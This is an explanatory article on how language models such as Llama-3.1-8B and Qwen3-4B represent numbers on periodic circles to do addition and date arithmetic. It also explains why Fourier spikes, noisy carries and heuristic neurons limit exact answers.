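A training procedure searched the activations for the part that holds the sum. It looked for a small set of directions along which swapping the activations between two prompts made the model give the other prompt's answer. With 16 directions, measured just after the MLP in layer 18, this worked for 96.6% of additions. In that MLP, 28 neurons had output that lay largely in these directions. The threshold for counting a neuron was chosen by eye, so the exact number has no special meaning.

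To find the periods, Feucht and colleagues trained probes to predict the cosine and sine of the sum for every whole-number period up to 150. They compared the directions the probes learned with the directions in which the neurons write. A neuron whose activity repeats each time the sum increases by 5 also writes to the circle of period 5, and neurons in the other groups likewise write to the circles that match their periods.

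The table shows how changing these neurons affected the model's accuracy. The addition task used numbers from 1 to 100. In the other tasks, the model had to give the day, month or hour up to one full cycle after a given one.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons set to zero | All others in that MLP set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% |
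| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% |

The 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of the MLP, yet the model still gets 86% of additions right when they are the only neurons left in that MLP. The model's other 31 layers were intact in this test, so the 28 neurons don't do the whole addition by themselves. The other layers also explain how the model still solves a quarter of the additions without the 28 neurons.

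Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

Reversing the signs does more damage than setting the neurons to zero, because the neurons then push the model toward wrong answers. The reversal turns each neuron's contribution by 180°, which is five integers away on a circle of period 10 and the wrong parity on a circle of period 2.

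### How the neurons add

Adding angles requires multiplication. Llama's MLPs can multiply directly because they are gated, meaning that each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a non-linear function to one, and multiplies the results.

In the task with hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one weighted sum for each number. In one neuron of period 5, the first sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, so their product is large for 15:00 plus six hours. For plain addition, none of the neurons separate the inputs this way, perhaps because earlier layers have already partly combined the two numbers.

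Each neuron writes in a fixed direction on its circle, and its activation determines the size and sign of its contribution. The contributions from neurons of the same period add up to an arrow that points to the phase of the sum. For 18 + 4 = 22, the target is 0° for period 2, 144° for period 5, 72° for period 10 and 36° for period 20. The arrows that Feucht and colleagues measured point close to these angles. As in the small networks for modular addition, no single neuron has to represent the answer.

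The clearest test of the theory involves the period-2 group, which has only two neurons. One pushes towards odd answers and the other towards even ones. When Feucht and colleagues set both to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, as the table of nested periods predicts.

### Months as decimal numbers

To answer "What is six months after August?", Llama adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle and a period of 12 seems to suit the question.

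Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving the sum between tasks. When they transferred the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" to a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. When they moved the activations for "six months after August" to an addition prompt, the model answered 14 and never named a month.

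The circle of months also appears too late to be used for the addition. Probes detected it at the position of the word "August" throughout the model, but at the last position, where the model computes the answer, they found it reliably only from layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum had appeared there.

The model's errors support the same explanation. Llama is always right when the sum of the month's number and the offset is 12 or less, but its accuracy falls to 55% when the sum is larger and the answer lies in a later year. If the model added on a circle of period 12, passing December would be no harder than passing June. Even when the model named the wrong month, its activations contained the correct sum in 63% of the transfers, for instance 30 when the question was which month comes twenty months after October. So the main difficulty is converting the sum to a month, and how the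 model does this is still unknown.

Weekdays are less clear because they have no standard numbering. The transfers worked best if Monday counted as 5, but changing the circles directly worked best if Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The two numberings could be compatible, since counting on from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10, which has the same phase as 0 on circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. This would require the altered sums to lie between 10 and 16.

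### Steering the sum

If the model uses these circles to produce its answer, setting them to a different number should change the answer. Feucht and colleagues tested this on a question about months, using the probes they had trained on addition. They set the phases for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 to those of a chosen sum. A sum of 6 should make the model answer June, whatever the question was.

On average, the answers followed the chosen sum in all four tasks. Since the probes were trained only on addition, this is good evidence that the tasks share the same circles. However, the results varied between prompts. The intervention worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January".

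The researchers also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size, which puts the activations far outside the model's usual range. The test shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they determine it at their normal size. Feucht and colleagues take the large factor as a sign that later computation partly overrides the features in layer 18.

### The echo at +100

When Feucht and colleagues transferred a sum of 14 from the months task to an addition prompt, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose, and 114 sometimes became the more likely answer. The same happened with hours and weekdays.

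They attribute this to the small sums in these tasks, for which the model never needs the hundreds digit. The transferred activations would then contain no information about that digit, so they would not clearly favor 14 or 114 as the answer to the addition prompt.

The second answer is exactly 100 away because integers 100 apart fall at the same point on all six circles. They would still match without the period-100 circle. With only periods 2, 5 and 10, however, 24 and 34 would also fall at the same points as 14. A second answer exactly 100 away therefore suggests that the transferred activations include the tens but not the hundreds.

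In ordinary addition, Llama must have another way to distinguish sums that differ by 100, because it rarely confuses 14 with 114 when it adds numbers up to 100. The linear part of the helix could distinguish them, or a digit circle for the hundreds. A circle with a period of 200 or 1,000 is also possible, and the search would have missed it because it covered periods only up to 150.

Period 100 can't be the answer, because a circle of that period can only increase the margin between sums that are far apart within the same hundred. Its role in the model might suggest otherwise, since only the addition task makes much use of it. Feucht and colleagues attribute this to addition being the only task with sums above 100.

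### Is this a residue number system?

Goodfire, the interpretability company that took part in the study, describes the code as something like a residue number system without coprime moduli. In Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, 17 is 1 on the circle of period 2, 2 on that of period 5, 7 on that of period 10 and 17 on that of period 100.

The comparison fits the addition, which needs no carries between circles. Llama can also avoid carries in the output because each answer up to 999 is a single token that it can score as a whole. Models that write one digit at a time have to work out the tens digit separately.

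The main advantage of a residue number system is its large range, which depends on the moduli being coprime. Llama's six periods are not coprime, and together they distinguish only 100 integers. Period 100 could do that alone, so a conventional residue number system would not need the other five.

The shorter periods are useful in Llama because its angles are imprecise, and these periods keep neighbouring integers apart. Goodfire gives a similar reason for them, though it calls the question somewhat open. The code is closer to decimal notation with extra periods for precision than to a residue number system, which also adds in all its periods in parallel. Llama uses most of its periods to separate neighbouring integers more widely, rather than to represent a larger range of integers.

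### How far the evidence reaches

The studies agree on the short periods but differ on the long ones, partly because they searched in different ways.

| Study | Models | Numbers | Periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Phi-2 | Two numbers up to 260 | 2, 2.5, 5, 10 and long waves |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Two numbers up to 99 | 2, 5, 10, 100 and a line |
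| Levy and Geva | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Single numbers up to 2,000 | 10 for each digit |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Two numbers up to 100 | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 |

Periods 2, 5 and 10 stand out in the Fourier transforms even when researchers aren't looking for them specifically. Period 2.5 is missing from the last row because Feucht and colleagues tested only whole-number periods.

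The exact values of the long periods are less certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark included 100 partly because the number system is decimal, and Feucht and colleagues followed them in using 50 and 100. Their probes also fitted many other long periods well. This is hard to avoid because a slow wave is nearly straight over part of its cycle, so a simple code for magnitude can look like a long-period wave. The neurons provide better evidence, because their activity repeats at these periods and they write to the circles with the same periods.

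The studies also differ in how directly they test whether a model uses the periods. Applying filters in GPT-2-XL, replacing activations in GPT-J and disabling neurons in Llama all changed the answers, which is stronger evidence than peaks in the embeddings or successful probes. The evidence for Llama is still incomplete, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their helix for a + b had less influence there than in the other two models they tested. They suggested that Llama's gated MLPs might be the reason.

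Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models whose internals researchers examined have at most about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The addition tests mostly used two numbers of up to three digits, with answers that fit in one token. Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming that other models have the mechanism they found, and they didn't test subtraction, such as asking for the month four months before July. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models that split numbers into digits to need extra steps. Larger models may also learn different methods.

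## Why periodic features do not guarantee correct arithmetic

Llama-3.1-8B represents sums on circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, but it often fails at tasks that require these sums. When *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested it on month questions with sums up to 96, it answered only 36.3% correctly. Fine-tuning pulled numbers with the same residue into tighter clusters, so the original circles were less precise than they could have been. The model also makes errors when converting a correct sum into a month.

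Researchers often detect periodic features by looking for spikes in a Fourier transform, where the power at one period is much higher than at neighbouring periods. A spike shows that something about the numbers repeats at that period, but exact arithmetic also requires that the network can read off each number's residue, that it uses the residue, and that noise never changes the answer.

### Spikes without usable residues

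Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of all the many language models they examined. The models included transformers such as DeepSeek-V3, linear recurrent networks such as Mamba (which read text in order and carry a running summary forward), and GloVe and FastText, older methods that derive a vector for each word from its neighbours in text. Even a count of how often each number appears in the training text has the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

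To test whether the spikes are useful, Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They trained linear probes to read a number's residue from its embedding. The table gives the probes' accuracy as Cohen's κ, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Source of the embeddings | κ for residue mod 2 | κ for residue mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
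| Gated DeltaNet (linear recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM (older recurrent network) | near 0 | near 0 |
| Number counts alone | near 0 | near 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but a linear probe could not recover the last digit from the LSTM at all.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues explain this with a theorem about residue classes. The Fourier power at period T and its fractions (T/2, T/3 and so on) measures how far apart the classes' average embeddings are. A probe can separate the classes only if the embeddings within each class are also close enough to their average, and Fourier power doesn't measure that.

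Their proof constructs embeddings with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of times T fits into n. Take the 25 numbers from 0 to 24, with T = 5 and A = 1. If B is 0.01, numbers with the same residue sit almost on top of one another, in five clusters near 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A linear probe can tell them apart perfectly.

If B is 10, each block of five numbers starts 10 positions after the previous one, so 0 to 4 stay at positions 0 to 4, 5 to 9 move to 10 to 14, and 10 to 14 move to 20 to 24. The average position is now 20 for residue 0, 21 for residue 1 and so on. These averages are still one step apart, so the power at period 5 hasn't changed. But along the line, the residues now repeat in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A linear probe for five classes can only cut the line into five stretches and assign a different residue to each, so it gets at most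 9 of the 25 numbers right. With 1,000 numbers and period 10, the limit is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

A non-linear readout could still recover the residue in this example, since every number has its own position. The theorem also concerns only the amount of power at a period, not whether that power stands out as a spike. With B = 10, the power at period 5 is lower than at the neighbouring periods.

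A visible spike can be just as useless when the values are noisy. Suppose each of 1,000 numbers has a single value, +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The Fourier transform combines all 1,000 values, so the power at period 2 is about eleven times the average at other periods. But a probe that classifies each number as even or odd from its own value is right only about 54% of the time. Similarly, a network that adds two numbers has to read those two correctly, and it can't reduce their noise by averaging over the others.

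The theorem's other half states that no linear probe can beat guessing if there is no power at period T. The proof shows only that all classes then have the same average, which doesn't rule out a probe that beats guessing. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 all have the value 0. The even and odd numbers both average 0, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. So power at period T is necessary only for probes that rely on differences between the class averages.

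### What makes residues usable

Fu and colleagues changed the training text in several ways to find out where usable residues come from. The spikes stayed nearly the same in every version, but the probes' accuracy varied.

| Training text | κ for residue mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
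| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by those from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number drawn at random, with its usual frequency | near 0 |

How often each number appears in the training text is therefore enough to produce Fourier spikes. To form usable residues, a network also needs to learn which words surround a number and which other numbers appear nearby.

The optimizer, the method that updates the weights during training, had a smaller effect that depended on the architecture. The transformer's κ for the last digit was 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2's was 76.7 with Muon and 80.1 with AdamW. The LSTM failed with both four and twelve layers. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's κ from near 0 to 85 for even and odd and to 39 for the last digit.

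In eight models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, linear probes recovered residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. They recovered residues mod 7 only from the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.

Even when a probe can read a residue from a network, the network may not use it. Fu and colleagues found that a model trained on the unchanged text later learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than one trained on randomly drawn numbers. But the second model also missed everything else about numbers that can be learned from the unchanged text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of residues.

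*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) directly tests whether small models trained on modular addition and subtraction use their periodic features. The models could still solve the task with only the average and five Fourier components of the MLP's activations. Removing these components lowered accuracy by about 99 percentage points.

### How tokens create sums modulo 1,000

A network can also learn usable residues from addition itself, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer puts up to three digits in each token, so each number in 456,789 + 123,456 = 580,245 takes two tokens. To produce the last token of the answer, the network has to add 789 and 456 mod 1,000, which gives 245. The full sum is 1,245, so 1 carries into the first token, which is 456 + 123 + 1 = 580.

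Each token of a long answer is a sum mod 1,000, plus 1 if there is a carry. Because 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000, the correct token also has the correct residue mod 2, 5 and 10. The networks that Fu and colleagues trained use the same weights for input and output numbers, so the need to produce correct residues directly shapes the embeddings.

In networks trained from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, probes could read residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When sums went up to only 999, so that every number fitted into one token and no sum wrapped round, the probes stayed near chance and the spikes differed between training runs. One of these networks still learned to add pairs it hadn't seen in training, so addition doesn't require embeddings with readable residues mod 2, 5 and 10. In six-digit addition, changing only the tokenizer made the same difference, with three-digit tokens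 leading to usable residues but not six-digit tokens.

The base used to write the numbers also matters. Training on addition in base 15 produced usable residues mod 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem, because 10 and 15 are products of coprime factors and 16 is not. This can't be the whole explanation, because 113 has no such factors either, and the network of Nanda and colleagues learned circles for addition mod 113.

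### When a carry depends on a narrow threshold

Carries are a problem even for models with usable residues. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the sum from left to right, one digit per token, so it needs to know the carry from the columns to the right before it has written their digits.

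Wen and colleagues describe everything to the right of a digit with one continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1. The hundreds themselves add up to 5, so the digit is 6, and the full sum is 651.

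In their model of the errors, the network estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The first term covers carries that are too low and the second those that are too high.

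A σ of about 0.05 fit Qwen3-4B best. With that value, the formula predicts almost no errors at Φ = 1.50, 2.3% at 1.10 and 42% at 1.01. Measured errors peaked near whole-number values of Φ, as predicted, and the formula accounted for 80% of their variation. In a sample of errors at the fifth digit, 93% were off by exactly one, as a wrong carry would cause. With five numbers to add, σ rose to about 0.25, and the formula then predicts errors in 4.6% of cases even at Φ = 1.50, the safest value.

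To test whether this quantity affects the output, Wen and colleagues pushed the activations towards a higher or lower carry. The output digit changed after pushes of 0.1 and 0.3 in two examples near a threshold, and after pushes of about 0.5 in two examples further away. This is direct evidence that the quantity affects the output, but it comes from only four examples.

They also trained a probe to detect wrong digits. It was right 82.4% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%. Their correction method uses two other probes, one for the sum of the current column and one for Φ. It replaces the model's digit if no carry close to the estimated Φ could explain that digit.

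The correction method raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of completely correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the right ones wrong. A simpler method, which replaces the model's digit with a probe's direct prediction of the correct one, got 89.1% of digits right, and it outperformed the correction method on the larger Qwen3-8B.

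The carry is the main source of the method's errors. With both probes and no tolerance for noise in the carry, the method got 86.7% of digits right. Using the true column sum instead of the probe's estimate raised this to 90.5%, while using the true carry raised it to 96.0%.

The errors may come from limited lookahead as well as noise. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that language models predict carries by looking only one digit ahead. If the next column adds up to 9, the carry depends on columns further to the right, and Φ is close to 1. Both explanations therefore predict errors when Φ is near a whole number.

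One could test the two explanations by keeping the next column at 9 and changing the one after it, so that Φ is 0.90 in some sums and 0.99 in others. The model should do equally well on both if it uses only the next digit, but make far more errors at 0.99 if noise is the cause.

### Why rounding fails for carries

Rounding removes noise only if there are gaps between the possible values. On a circle of period 10, whole numbers with different last digits are at least 36° apart, so rounding corrects a small error in the angle. The window rule works for the same reason, because its candidates are a full period apart.

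The carry potential has no such gaps. The sum of 4,999,999,999 and 5,000,000,000 is 9,999,999,999, and adding 1 to the second number produces a carry through every column. At the first digit, Φ rises from 0.999999999 to 1. Each additional column makes the smallest possible distance below 1 ten times narrower, so with enough columns, any fixed amount of noise exceeds it.

Carries are hard to determine in one step by rounding a continuous value. Adding from right to left avoids this problem because each column's total, including the carry from the column before, is a whole number. If the threshold for carrying is 9.5, an error of less than half a unit doesn't change the carry, however long the numbers are.

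### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models have no general method for arithmetic and instead rely on many partial rules, each of which makes some answers more likely. The study calls these rules a "bag of heuristics" and places them between an algorithm and memorization.

Nikankin and colleagues examined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, focusing on Llama 3 8B. One neuron responds to differences between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when a result has a certain last digit, or when both inputs are equal. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

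An automatic procedure compared the inputs that activated each neuron most strongly with the inputs that each rule covers. If at least 60% matched, it assigned the rule to the neuron. It found a matching rule for 91% of the important neurons. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the questions that the rule covers, and by less on other questions.

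They also compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers to see why the model fails. On average, more rule neurons covered the questions it got wrong than the ones it got right. But together these neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer, which means, in the terms used for the small networks, that the margin was too narrow.

### The same neurons under two descriptions

Much of this evidence fits the circle-based account equally well. In the 158 example, the range from 150 to 180 and the last digit 8 leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a second range can rule out 168 and 178. This combines a rough magnitude with a residue, as the window rule does. One can also describe the last-digit neurons as a set of waves, like the lookup units in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

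The two accounts also concern the same part of the model. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from Llama 3 8B's activations starting at layer 16. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found that the circles start to appear around layer 15.

The accounts disagree about whether the neurons are coordinated. If the neurons form circles, those for different last digits belong to one system, and each answer's score depends only on its distance from the correct answer. If they form a bag of heuristics, the rules are independent, so the rule for one digit can be strong while the rule for another is weak or missing.

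Some evidence supports coordination, including the matching groups among Llama's 28 neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in some layers a helix with nine parameters describes the activations for a + b better than 27 principal components do. Unrelated rules would be unlikely to fit such a compact description. Other evidence points to separate rules. For example, a neuron that responds when both inputs are equal is hard to explain with a circle that represents their sum. Nikankin and colleagues therefore call Fourier features only a partial view of the mechanism. However, their study covers four operations, and the circles mainly explain addition.

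A more detailed version of the experiment could help to show whether the rules are independent. Researchers would switch off the neurons for sums ending in 8 and measure accuracy separately for each last digit. If the rules are independent, accuracy should fall only for sums ending in 8. If the neurons belong to a circle of period 10, accuracy should also fall for sums ending in 7 and 9, because the same neurons help to represent their positions.

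A stronger test would replace the activity of all the later MLPs with a few clean waves, as *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* does in small models. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, replacing the scores with clean cosines improved the results. If a language model also improved, especially on sums it normally gets wrong, its errors would come from noise in a shared mechanism. If it got worse, the activity that the waves leave out must have been contributing to correct answers. Studies of larger models have done only parts of this test, such as replacing the activations for a single number or keeping 28 neurons in one MLP.

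### Four conditions for exact answers

A network that determines an integer from its residues and a rough magnitude must meet four conditions for every input. Researchers have observed each condition fail.

| Condition | What happens otherwise | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|
| The range covers all possible answers | Two answers share every phase | Llama gave 114 a high probability alongside 14 after Feucht and colleagues transferred activations |
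| The residues are usable | The network can't identify the last digit | The LSTM of Fu and colleagues had strong spikes, but probes could only guess |
| The magnitude error is below half a period | The answer is wrong by a multiple of the period | GPT-2-XL without long periods was off by 10, 50 or 100 |
| The margin is larger than the noise | A wrong candidate gets the highest score | Qwen3-4B produced wrong carries near whole-number thresholds |

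The period in the third row is the least common multiple of the short periods. For periods of 2, 5 and 10 it is 10, so the magnitude error has to stay below 5.

The first condition depends only on the periods and any separate magnitude code, so one can check it by calculation. The other three depend on the trained network and may hold for most inputs but not all. They can also partly compensate for one another. For example, robust reconstruction tolerates more noise if the network uses only part of the range.

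An answer with several tokens has to meet the conditions at every token. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines close carries, which occur in about 20% of the columns in long additions. In some models, errors at close carries appear to be independent and equally likely at each one. If the chance of an error is 1% at each close carry, a sum of two 75-digit numbers, with about 15 close carries, will be wrong about 14% of the time.
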